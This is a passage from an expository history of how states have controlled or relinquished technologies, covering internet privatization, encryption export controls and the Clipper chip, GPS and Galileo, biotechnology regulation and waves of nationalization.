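Accounts differ on how much Roberts offered AT&T. *What if?* (eagle!wdr, 1981), a sarcastic post on the Usenet discussion network, quotes a 1978 article in which Roberts said that ARPA had asked AT&T about "taking over part of the ARPANET" and running a public service. Roberts later told an interviewer that AT&T's Washington office was excited, because leased lines brought in revenue, but that Bell Labs found the network incompatible with the company's plans. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, remembers a smaller offer. He wrote in *New journal article on IMPs, modems and gateways* (Cerf, 2019),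 an email discussion among internet historians, that as far as he knew ARPA only invited AT&T to take part. Roberts is probably the better witness because he made the approach, but even his 1978 account describes a takeover of only part of the network.

AT&T's managers thought the technology too impractical and unstable for a universal service, according to the history blog post *the backbone introduction* (2018). They may also have had a legal objection, because a telephone company was responsible for the security of what it carried. A summary of a 1970 panel, which a scholar quotes in Cerf's email discussion, records AT&T's concern that messages passed through switches controlled by third parties, who could read them. The 1956 antitrust settlement also limited AT&T mostly to telephone service.

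The network that AT&T turned down, ARPANET, was a small experiment. By mid-1974 it had 46 sites and had cost roughly $10 million. Owning it would not have given AT&T control of packet switching, because other companies could build similar networks. BBN set up one of them, Telenet, and hired Roberts to run it. GTE, the second-largest American telephone company, bought Telenet in 1979 for about $58 million. Abbate's *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet* describes how computer makers and telephone carriers competed to sell network services in the 1970s and 1980s, and none dominated the market.

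ARPA also paid for a study of how to hand over the network. In *ARPANET Management Study*, Baran, Caulkins and colleagues (1974) warned against giving any bidder a monopoly. They proposed an industry consortium to settle payments between networks, set common standards and keep the market open to new firms, while ARPA kept the part it needed for experiments. The Defense Department instead moved ARPANET to its own Defense Communications Agency in July 1975. Military use had made a transfer to a private owner harder. Government agencies, most of them military, accounted for 15 of the 23 sites added between March 1972 and June 1974.

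### The NSFNET backbone

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds research, built the network that replaced ARPANET. Its NSFNET backbone connected five supercomputer centres in 1986 and was soon too slow for the traffic. In 1987 the NSF asked for bids to upgrade and run it. It chose the cheapest of three acceptable bids, a $14 million proposal from Merit (a consortium of Michigan universities), IBM and the telephone company MCI. IBM promised $10 million of equipment and services, the state of Michigan $5 million, and MCI cheap use of its lines.

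Kesan and Shah, in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, trace how the backbone then passed into private hands. ARPANET closed in 1990, leaving NSFNET as the centre of the American internet for several years.

| Period | Main American network | Who paid | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1975 | ARPANET | ARPA | ARPA, with BBN as contractor |
| 1975–1990 | ARPANET | Defense Department | Defense Communications Agency, with contractors |
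| 1988–1995 | NSFNET | The NSF, with contributions from Michigan, IBM and MCI | Merit, IBM and MCI |
| From 1995 | Several connected backbones | Customers | Private carriers |

The NSF allowed NSFNET to carry only traffic that supported research and education, so Lexis, a legal database company, could use it to serve law students but not the lawyers at Apple. The NSF knew this rule would encourage companies to build their own networks. In February 1991 three of them, PSI, CERFnet and UUNET, agreed to connect their networks so their customers could exchange commercial traffic without using the government's backbone.

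In September 1990 the NSF's contractors Merit, IBM and MCI created a non-profit company, Advanced Network Services (ANS), to operate NSFNET. ANS also sold commercial connections over the same equipment. Rivals complained that a public contract was subsidizing their competitor, and Congress held hearings in March 1992. Later that year Congress relaxed the ban on commercial traffic to allow traffic that made the network more useful for research and education.

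In 1990, Stephen Wolff, who ran the NSF's networking division, distinguished commercialization, which meant letting businesses use and supply the network, from privatization, which meant ending the government's role in providing or subsidizing it. The 1992 change was a step towards commercialization, and the NSF was already planning privatization. After industry groups submitted more than 240 pages of comments on its draft plan, the NSF settled on a design in which several private backbones would meet at four exchange points, run by Sprint, MFS, Ameritech and Pacific Bell. The regional networks that served universities then had to find a commercial carrier. None met the October 1994 deadline, but they moved over the next six months, and the NSF retired its backbone on 30 April 1995.

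Little property changed hands in 1995, because MCI's lines and IBM's equipment had never belonged to the state. The NSF had directed NSFNET by contract, and it ended the contract. But the public investment had been large. Kesan and Shah report that the NSF spent over $200 million on the programme and that other public bodies, including state universities, probably spent more than $2 billion on networks connected to it.

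### Was the handover a success?

*Commercialization of the Internet* (Greenstein 2001) finds that selling internet access went far better than experience with other government technologies would have predicted. Universities already had the modems, software and staff to connect their users, so a company could copy the arrangement and add a billing system. Access was profitable on a small scale, so thousands of firms entered, including many in small towns. By contrast, private nuclear power and private rockets had needed much more than legal permission to get started. Greenstein also credits luck, since the World Wide Web appeared just as the NSF was withdrawing and gave the public a reason to go online.

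Kesan and Shah are more critical, though they assume privatization was the right policy. The NSF set no rule requiring the new backbones to connect with one another on equal terms, so a few large carriers could refuse newcomers or charge them heavily. The two accounts are compatible because competition was fierce among the companies that sold access to households but weaker among the carriers those companies depended on.

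There was almost no organized opposition to the handover. Janet Abbate's *Privatizing the Internet* (2010) describes how the NSF balanced the interests of scientists who wanted an academic network, politicians such as Al Gore who wanted a wider one for research and education, and companies that wanted to sell services. But both political parties favoured deregulation, and no government department depended on the backbone for revenue the way Britain's Post Office had depended on the telegraph.

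### The end of oversight of domain names

The American government kept control of one part of the internet, the domain name system, for another two decades. The system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. It relies on a single master list of endings such as .com and .uk, and the Commerce Department had to approve changes to it. Network Solutions, a private contractor, had a monopoly on registering the most popular names. Kesan and Shah describe how this monopoly raised the company's value from $3.9 million, when it was sold in 1995, to $21 billion.

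In 1998 the government recognized a new non-profit corporation in California, ICANN, to coordinate the system under agreements with the Commerce Department. Other governments disliked this American supervision, and their objections grew after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 the department announced that it would withdraw, on condition that no government or group of governments took its place. Some Republicans in Congress called this a surrender of American property, and four states sued to stop the withdrawal, but a judge refused to intervene. The department's contract expired on 1 October 2016.

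ICANN was still subject to Californian law, and the Commerce Department kept a separate agreement that limits the price of .com names. By then, however, the US government had little influence over the internet's technical design. Vermeer cites a government request to change internet protocols to give investigators lawful access to communications. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the open body of engineers that writes the protocols, refused.

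### Encryption as published mathematics

Until the 1970s, strong encryption was mostly a government business, because diplomats and armies needed it and few companies did. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, employed most of the country's encryption experts. Computer networks then created a commercial demand for encryption, and university researchers found a new method suited to commercial use.

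Older ciphers required two people to share a secret key before they could write to each other. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way around this, called public-key cryptography, and a year later three researchers at MIT produced a practical version, RSA. A user multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, then publishes *n* and another number, *e*. Anyone can now encrypt a message *m*, written as a number:

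*c* = *m*^*e* mod *n*

Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The user decrypts the result with a private number, *d*:

*m* = *c*^*d* mod *n*

Anyone who knows the primes *p* and *q* can easily calculate *d*, but if the primes are large enough, nobody has found a practical way to calculate it from *n* and *e* alone on an ordinary computer.

A state that wanted to control public-key encryption had no factory or mineral to seize. Secrecy did not help much either. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had discovered essentially the same methods by 1973, and GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997, but the Americans still found the methods independently.

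The NSA first tried to slow cryptography research. It asked the NSF to stop funding the work, without success. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter warning that a planned symposium could violate arms export rules. Vermeer attributes the warning to the NSA, though the NSA employee who sent it wrote as a private member of the institute. The press treated the letter as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings.

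Secrecy orders gave the government stronger control. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency considers it dangerous to national security. In 1978, at the NSA's request, it issued orders to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. Both protested publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within months. A secrecy order could not have kept RSA secret, because its inventors described it in print before they applied for a patent.

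The NSA then discussed the problem in public, which was unusual for it. From 1979 it worked with the NSF and a national association of universities, and researchers accepted a limited review of papers before publication. Vermeer considers this the most successful period of control. That control depended on consent, which weakened as banks, hospitals and shops began to need encryption.

### Export licences and the Clipper chip

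American law classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. The NSA reviewed the applications and judged products largely by the length of their keys. A key of *k* bits (binary digits) has 2^*k* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all.

| Key length | Possible keys | Position in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | Fairly easy to export from 1992; a French student broke a 40-bit key in about eight days in 1995 |
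| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | The federal government's own standard since 1977; a machine costing less than $250,000 broke it in 56 hours in 1998 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Legal to sell at home; hard to export, with exceptions such as banking, until 2000 |

Software companies did not want to maintain two versions of each product, and some sold the one with weaker encryption everywhere. Companies that sold both, as Netscape did with its web browser, gave foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere.

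In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would give the public strong encryption but keep a way in for the police. The NSA designed it, mainly for telephones, and kept its cipher secret. A call would work as follows:

1. The two telephones agreed on a temporary key, and their chips used it to scramble the conversation.
2. Each chip also sent out its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, which it had encrypted with a permanent key of its own.
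3. The government held every permanent key in two halves, one at a Commerce Department agency and the other at the Treasury.
4. Agents with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, obtain both halves, recover the temporary key and listen.

The administration persuaded AT&T to put the chip in a secure telephone that the company had planned to sell with the 56-bit standard. Hardly anyone outside the government wanted one. The scheme was voluntary, so criminals could avoid it, and a foreign buyer had no reason to choose a telephone that American agents could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at Bell Labs, showed that users could get around the chip's provision for police access. The receiving chip checked the police data with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try forged data until some passed, usually in less than an hour, and then use the strong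 encryption without leaving the police a usable key.

### Why the controls collapsed

By then free software had undermined the licences. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email with public-key methods, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for almost three years before dropping the case in January 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover printed books, so people abroad could legally scan the pages and rebuild the software.

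Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules, arguing that source code was speech and that the First Amendment therefore protected his right to publish it. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999. It later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before it could do so.

The business case may have mattered more. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Vermeer cites the council's evidence that American software firms were losing sales to foreign competitors that didn't face the same export limits. That year the administration moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department, and it raised the permitted key length in steps. Other governments were easing their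 restrictions too. France, which had restricted encryption even at home, announced in January 1999 that it would let people use it freely. A year later the United States allowed companies to export encryption of almost any strength to private customers in most countries, usually after a single technical review.

Vermeer thinks the controls still probably limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, though motivated users could get it, including the people the NSA most wanted to overhear. The controls also harmed the United States. Many systems went on accepting the weak "export-grade" ciphers for compatibility, and attackers could exploit this long after 2000. Researchers found a related flaw in a radio standard for emergency services as late as 2023.

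The best explanation for this mixed record is that licensing restricts companies, which have products to sell and assets to lose, far more effectively than it restricts the spread of ideas. The NSA could make Netscape weaken its browser, but it could not take published equations out of circulation. Software that stays on its owner's computers is easier to control than a published program. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that after a June 2026 directive required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to two AI models, the company switched them off for everyone.

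Secret ownership gave the state more than licensing did. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world, for about $5.75 million. They rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. Journalists revealed the arrangement in 2020 when they published internal histories of it. This was a state takeover of a working private company on security grounds, and a public list of nationalizations compiled before 2020 would have missed it.

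### GPS

The armed forces wanted satellite navigation to guide ships, aircraft and missiles. The Navy's Transit system was in use by 1964, and in 1973 the Defense Department combined several later projects into the Global Positioning System. The department launched the first GPS satellite in 1978 and declared the full system operational in 1995.

Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light, *c*, to get its distance from the satellite. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, by an unknown amount *b*, so each satellite *i* gives one equation:

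√[(*x* − *xᵢ*)² + (*y* − *yᵢ*)² + (*z* − *zᵢ*)²] = *c* × (measured travel time*ᵢ* − *b*)

A GPS receiver must solve for four unknowns, its position (*x*, *y*, *z*) and its clock error, so it needs signals from four satellites. The receiver never transmits anything, so the owner of the satellites cannot count or bill the users of an open signal.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the Reagan administration publicly promised to make GPS available to civilian aircraft of all countries once the system was ready. The designers had already included a civilian signal, and companies were already developing receivers, so work on civilian GPS began before the promise, though people often date it from then.

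The military still did not want enemies to have GPS's full accuracy, so from March 1990 it added errors to the civilian signal, a policy it called selective availability. GPS signals travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny errors in the broadcast time could make a civilian position wrong by up to about 100 metres. During the Gulf War the military had to switch the errors off, because it had too few military receivers and had given many soldiers civilian ones.

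Meanwhile, other parts of the government were paying to correct the degraded signal. The Coast Guard set up radio stations at known locations, which compared their true positions with the GPS reading and broadcast the correction to nearby ships. In 1996 President Clinton promised to end selective availability within ten years, and he did so on 1 May 2000. Accuracy improved overnight to 20 metres or better. By then the military had learned to jam the civilian signal over a particular region, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal everywhere.

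In Wolff's terms, the government commercialized GPS without privatizing it. Private firms make the receivers and build the satellites under contract, but the government owns the satellites and the Space Force operates them. More than 50 years after the programme began, the satellites are still at the top level of the scale of control. One reason for the government to keep the system is that the armed forces depend on it. The other is that a private owner could hardly make money from a signal that anyone can receive for free.

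### Why Europe built Galileo

The European Commission proposed a separate system, Galileo, in February 1999, while the United States was still degrading the civilian GPS signal. Clinton's decision to end this the next year resolved the complaint about accuracy, but Europeans still depended on signals that a foreign military could switch off or jam, with no guarantee of service. They also wanted a share of the market for receivers and the skills to build such systems. President Chirac of France warned that without Galileo Europe would become a technological vassal. The United States lobbied against the project, partly because one of the planned Galileo signals overlapped with a new American military signal, so it would have been hard to jam Galileo's without jamming its own. In 2004 the two sides agreed on a different signal design.

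Galileo was also a test of whether private investors would own a navigation system. The European Commission planned to give a consortium a 20-year concession if the consortium paid about two-thirds of the deployment cost. The talks collapsed in 2007. The companies had argued over how to divide the work, and they did not believe they could earn enough while GPS was free. The European Union then paid for the satellites itself and kept ownership of them. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, with an open signal for the public and an encrypted one for governments. Russia and China have also built state-owned global navigation systems.

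## Biotechnology

Genetic engineering, the deliberate alteration of an organism's DNA, can produce medicines or make germs more dangerous. The American government paid for much of the early research, as it had for computers and the internet, then left the industry to private companies and regulated it. The United States had already given up biological weapons when scientists learned to move genes between organisms in 1973, which may explain why the government never took over the technology.

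### The American weapons programme

The US Army began developing biological weapons at Camp Detrick, Maryland, in 1943. It owned the laboratories and factories, as it owned the plants that made the atomic bomb. It left the drug companies private, even though growing mould for penicillin took some of the same skills as growing anthrax. George W. Merck, who headed one of those companies, directed the early wartime research. The Army built a factory for anthrax bombs in Indiana but never put it into production. After the war it leased the factory to Pfizer, which made antibiotics there.

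On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and they worried that poorer countries could copy them cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It banned developing, producing or possessing these weapons but did not provide for inspections.

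The decision also weakened the military's claim to lead policy on biology. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, notes that the Defense Department does not lead in protecting the country from biological threats, because American policy allows only defensive work. More than two dozen committees share the job.

### Asilomar and the NIH rules

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California used enzymes to cut DNA and join a foreign gene to a small ring of bacterial DNA. Bacteria took up the ring and copied the gene whenever they multiplied. Some scientists feared that bacteria altered by this method, known as recombinant DNA, might spread cancer. In 1974 a group of leading researchers called for a halt to the riskiest experiments, and Vermeer reports that university and industrial laboratories everywhere complied.

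About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to go ahead, with stricter safety precautions for experiments judged riskier. Weapons were not on the agenda. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus, while their government was secretly building a new weapons programme around molecular biology.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules based on this approach in June 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The rules bound only institutions that took NIH money, so companies could choose whether to follow them. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, made the rules binding on everyone in the city. In 1978 the NIH extended them to some companies by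 letting universities patent recombinant DNA inventions on condition that the firms they licensed followed the rules.

Congress considered doing the same for the whole country. Leung counts sixteen bills and dates them to 1978, though some of the best known came a year earlier, including Senator Edward Kennedy's proposal for a national commission to regulate the research. None passed, which Leung attributes partly to lobbying by scientists, who now said they had overstated the risks. Experiments gave this some support, suggesting that the usual laboratory bacteria were unlikely to establish themselves in people.

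Even Kennedy's commission would have left the laboratories with their owners. The bills' failure shows that Congress was reluctant to regulate biologists, but it provides little evidence about state ownership, which no one seriously proposed.

### Patents and the 1986 framework

Ananda Chakrabarty, an engineer at General Electric, altered a bacterium to break down crude oil. The Patent Office refused him a patent because the bacterium was alive. On 16 June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he could patent it. Opponents had warned the court about the dangers of genetic engineering. The majority replied that such judgments belonged to Congress, and noted that Congress had already barred patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. Congress made no similar exception for engineered bacteria.

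The Bayh–Dole Act of December 1980 let universities and small businesses own the inventions they made with federal money. The government kept a free licence for its own use, much as it had under the long form of its wartime research contracts. It could also force an owner to license an invention that nobody was developing.

Leung reports that the number of biotechnology patents granted each year rose from 1,831 in 1982 to 4,864 in 1993. The ruling and the act must have contributed to this growth, but they didn't start the industry. Boyer had co-founded Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria. By 1980, according to Leung, investors had put about $600 million into small genetic engineering firms.

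In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework, which divided biotechnology products among three existing agencies. The Food and Drug Administration took food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture took crops and animal vaccines, and the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and some other microbes. The framework relied on existing laws and focused on what a product was for rather than how it was made. A company selling insulin from engineered bacteria needed approval because insulin is a drug. This arrangement is licensed private ownership, the fifth of the six levels of control.

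### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the following two years its leaders set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for making vaccines and medicines. The defence ministry paid for its secret work and decided what it should produce. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said it had more than 30,000 employees at its peak and a factory in Kazakhstan designed to make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in wartime. Britain learned the scale of the programme from a defector in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

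Biopreparat is weaker evidence than it seems that a state keeps control of biotechnology when it still wants biological weapons. The Soviet state owned nearly all industry, so it would have owned Biopreparat even if the organization had only ever made vaccines. The weapons work explains Biopreparat's secrecy, its military direction and probably its size.

The American programme before 1969 is a fairer test, since private ownership was possible there. During the 26 years in which the United States sought biological weapons, the government owned the facilities that made them but did not take over the drug industry.

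### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the aim of reading the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. The NIH shared the American part of the work with the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's research on how radiation damages genes. The Wellcome Trust, a charity, paid for much of the work in Britain. Universities and research institutes did most of the sequencing, so the project is hard to classify in a count of state programmes.

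In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the leading maker of sequencing machines announced a private rival, soon named Celera. It planned to sell subscriptions to its data and to patent some genes. The public project broke the genome into large pieces, worked out where each belonged, and then sequenced them. Celera shredded the whole genome at once and used computers to put the fragments in order by their overlaps. If fragments fall at random, the share of the genome they miss is roughly:

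missed share = *e*^(−*c*)

Here *c* is the average number of fragments covering each point. Celera's own data covered the genome about 5.1 times, which would leave about 0.6% of it uncovered. Adding the public project's data, which anyone could download, raised coverage to about eight times and lowered the uncovered share to about 0.03%. Repeated stretches of DNA made the real task harder, but the formula shows how much a private company could gain from its public competitor.

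In response to Celera, the Wellcome Trust increased its funding and the public project brought forward its target for a rough draft. Talks about collaboration broke down over access to the data. In March 2000 President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that the raw sequence should be free to scientists everywhere, and biotechnology shares fell sharply. The two teams announced their drafts together on 26 June.

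The government never tried to take over Celera, but the free data made Celera's subscriptions hard to sell. The company turned to drug development in 2002 and later gave its sequence to the public database. The economist Heidi Williams found that genes Celera had held as private data attracted 20 to 30% less later research and product development than comparable genes that had been public from the start. A state that wants a technology to be widely available can therefore undercut a private owner by publishing a substitute, if it can produce one.

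### Controls on dangerous pathogens

The government regulated access to germs more tightly than it regulated genetic engineering. A 1996 law controlled transfers of the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, killing five people and injuring seventeen. Congress responded by restricting who could hold select agents and requiring laboratories to register them. The FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, who killed himself before he could be tried. If the FBI was right, state ownership of the laboratory did not prevent the anthrax from being misused.

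The attacks also made the state a much larger customer. Leung puts American spending on biodefence at $685 million in 2001 and more than $8 billion in 2009. By 2014 the Defense Department was supplying about two-thirds of federal money for synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms.

Another dispute concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had adapted bird flu to pass through the air between ferrets. The government began reviewing the research of this kind that it funded more closely. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the most dangerous projects. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report from 虎嗅网, 40 projects stopped, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

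The permanent rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. They list seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection or recreating an extinct germ, and ban federal funding for research likely to produce any of them if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent panel reviews borderline proposals, and those who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, said in the same news report that the policy could be too loose or too strict. The suspended projects were to stay suspended until the NIH issued its own guidance, due within 120 days, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

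Most of these controls still depend on federal money, as the 1976 rules did.

| Control | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Select agent rules (1996, expanded after 2001) | Anyone in the United States who holds a listed germ or toxin |
| NIH laboratory rules (1976, with later revisions) | Institutions with NIH funding |
| Policy on high-risk research (July 2026) | Researchers and institutions with federal life-science funding |
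| DNA screening policy (November 2026) | Federally funded researchers, who must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers |
| Limits on investment abroad (proposed October 2026) | American investors in certain foreign biotechnology |

According to a footnote in the July policy, only a new law could stop dangerous research at every American organization. In August the NIH proposed replacing its laboratory rules with a policy on all biohazards (*Request for Comment*, NIH, 2026), but that policy too would be a condition of funding. The DNA policy requires suppliers to check their customers and orders, which had been voluntary. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports experts' complaints that the policy omits privately funded researchers and the DNA-making machines already in laboratories. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds that the industry supports legal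 screening requirements, so opposition from companies can't be the main reason Congress has not acted.

The United States has responded to rivalry with China by adding controls on who may invest and sell. The Treasury's October proposal would bar many American investments in Chinese biotechnology. Under the BIOSECURE Act, the government was due to name "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). Neither measure gives the government a share in any company.

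### Why the industry stayed private

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons probably had less effect on who owned biotechnology than the timing suggests. The Army's long coexistence with private drug companies shows that the government could pursue biological weapons without taking over the industry. The decision more likely prevented a secret military branch of genetic engineering, with classified research and restricted patents, like the one that developed around nuclear technology. Such a branch would have changed many biologists' careers, but Genentech might still have existed alongside it, as private nuclear power stations exist alongside weapons laboratories.

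The low cost of genetic engineering explains how governments controlled it better than it explains why they did not take ownership. In Vermeer's comparison of technologies, nuclear technology and genetic engineering both involve physical materials that a government can control, but only nuclear technology is very expensive to enter. By the late 1970s many university laboratories could splice genes. Seizing a few of them would not have contained the technology, so rules on funding and on dangerous germs made more sense. But the first computers were also expensive and most of their makers stayed private, so high cost alone does not lead to state ownership.

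Self-regulation at Asilomar helped scientists avoid a federal law. It did not prevent a government takeover, because nobody in power was proposing one. The meeting did not discuss weapons and had no bearing on them.

The existing drug industry seems to have been the most important factor. Companies such as Eli Lilly, which sold Genentech's insulin from 1982, already knew how to test, manufacture and distribute medicines, and the government could buy what it needed from them. Where a government thought private firms were too slow, it did become an owner, even without a military purpose. In 1980 Britain's National Enterprise Board, which had founded the chip company Inmos, took a 44% stake in a new biotechnology company, Celltech. Ministers and scientists feared that only foreigners would profit from British discoveries. The state sold its stake within a few years.

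## Waves of nationalization and privatization since 1914

Takeovers and sales of companies by states have come in waves, often in many countries at once, so the chance that a state takes over a company depends on the decade as well as on the technology. In the late 1940s, a British government bought whole industries and kept them. By the time Britain's National Enterprise Board bought into Celltech, Margaret Thatcher's government was starting to sell state companies.

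### Wartime control and European nationalization

The governments that fought the First World War took control of large parts of industry, and most later returned them. Britain took charge of its railways in August 1914 and returned them in 1921. Its Ministry of Munitions had more than 200 national factories by 1918 and closed or sold most of them after the armistice. The main exception was Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalized large-scale industry in 1918 and kept it.

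In the 1930s some European states took ownership of companies in peacetime. Italy's Fascist government rescued the big banks in 1933 and acquired their shares in industrial companies. France took over its aircraft makers from 1936 and its main railways in 1938. A larger wave followed the Second World War. Britain's Labour government nationalized the Bank of England, coal, railways, electricity, gas and most of the steel industry, which together made up about a fifth of the economy. France took over Renault, its largest banks and most of its energy companies.

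Risk consultancy RANE's *The History and Possible Future of Nationalizations* (2012) links nationalization to regime change through revolution or conquest. This fits France, where the new government accused Renault's owner of working for the Germans, but not Britain, where Labour came to power through an election.

### Foreign companies in developing countries

The next wave is the best documented. Stephen Kobrin, an American scholar of international business, listed the expropriations of foreign investors in 79 developing countries. He counted acts, defining one as the "forced divestment of any number of firms in a single industry" in one country and year (quoted in Charles Kennedy, *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, 1992). Counting firms would have been misleading, because Chile's seizure of the huge Anaconda copper company would have counted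 for far less than Sri Lanka's seizure of 233 tea estates.

Minor (1994) extended the list to 1992. The combined counts are roughly as follows.

| Period | Acts of expropriation |
|---|---|
| 1960–64 | 55 |
| 1965–69 | 80 |
| 1970–74 | 250 |
| 1975–79 | 170 |
| 1980–86 | 16 |
| 1987–92 | none |

Assuming the number of countries stayed at 79, the average country expropriated an industry about once every two years in the 1970s. At the 1980 to 1992 rate, it would have done so about once every 64 years.

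A few governments were responsible for most of the wave. In Kennedy's slightly longer list, 28 governments carried out 374 of the 598 acts between 1960 and 1985. More than 300 governments held power in those countries over the same period. Most of the 28 had taken power by force, in countries where foreigners, often from the former colonial power, owned the main industries.

Kobrin gave several explanations for the decline. By 1976, governments had taken almost all the foreign mines and oilfields, and governments still wary of foreign firms had learned to regulate them. Colonial rule was also receding into the past, and countries in debt needed foreign capital. The first explanation matters when calculating a base rate, because takeovers can become less frequent when little is left to take, even if governments are as willing as before.

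### Oil

Mexico nationalized its foreign oil companies in 1938 and Iran in 1951, and both times the companies shut the country out of world markets. In *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization*, Kobrin (1985) argues that these examples deterred other governments. The North African takeovers of 1971 then encouraged them by showing that the companies' sanctions no longer worked.

Other oil producers soon negotiated for a share. A United Nations report describes an agreement that gave them 25% of their concessions from January 1973, rising in stages to 51%. The companies received somewhat more than the book value of their equipment, but nothing for the oil still underground. Saudi Arabia had taken over its whole oil industry by 1980.

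*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) finds that governments are more likely to nationalize when oil prices are high and political institutions are weak. Their earlier VoxEU summary, *High oil prices and return resource nationalism*, counts 73 takeovers between 1960 and 2002, mostly in the 1970s.

It isn't obvious why a high price should lead to a takeover. A government could raise taxes whenever the price rose and leave a more efficient private company in charge. But the government both signs the contract and enforces it, so only its own interest stops it from breaking its word. In a much simplified version of the argument, it seizes the company if:

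*G*(*P*) > *L* / *r*

Here *G* is the profit the government can seize now, which grows with the oil price *P*. *L* is the income it will lose each later year because a state company is less efficient, and *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future.

Suppose a takeover would cost the government $300 million a year and it discounts at 10%, so the loss is worth $3 billion today. It would seize the company in a boom, when there is $4 billion to take, but not in a normal year, when there is $1 billion. A leader who expects to lose power soon might discount at 40%, which shrinks the loss to $750 million, and would seize the company in either year. Mahdavi (2020) finds that leaders' expectations of staying in power do affect the decision.

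The North African takeovers came two years before the price of oil quadrupled, so prices can't be the whole explanation. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, tested several causes together, using the founding of a national oil company as his measure of nationalization. High prices, earlier takeovers elsewhere and weak checks on the government all made nationalization more likely. Iran was an exception, nationalizing in 1951 when prices were low. Mahdavi points out that Britain had been getting much more of the profit from Iranian oil than Iran had, while the United States and Saudi Arabia shared the profit from Saudi oil almost equally.

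### Privatization and the return of state ownership

Megginson and Netter (2001), in *From State to Market*, define privatization as a government's deliberate sale of state-owned companies or assets to private buyers. They credit Thatcher's government with introducing it in the early 1980s. British Telecom was one of the early sales, and by 2001 more than 100 governments had adopted privatization. However, Chang, Hevia and Loayza (2010), in *Privatization and Nationalization Cycles*, cite research that finds a first wave of privatization in Latin America between the 1870s and the 1920s.

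Governments raised $40 billion from privatization sales in 1988 and $180 billion in 2000, according to *Size and Impact of Privatisation* (Megginson, Netter and Chahyadi, 2005). The total fell below $50 billion in 2003 and recovered to $95 billion in 2004. The change was greatest in the former communist countries, where Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues report that the private sector's share of the economy rose from very little to between 60% and 90%. Oil mostly stayed with the state. According to Mahdavi's figures, national oil companies controlled at least 73% of the world's reserves in 2012.

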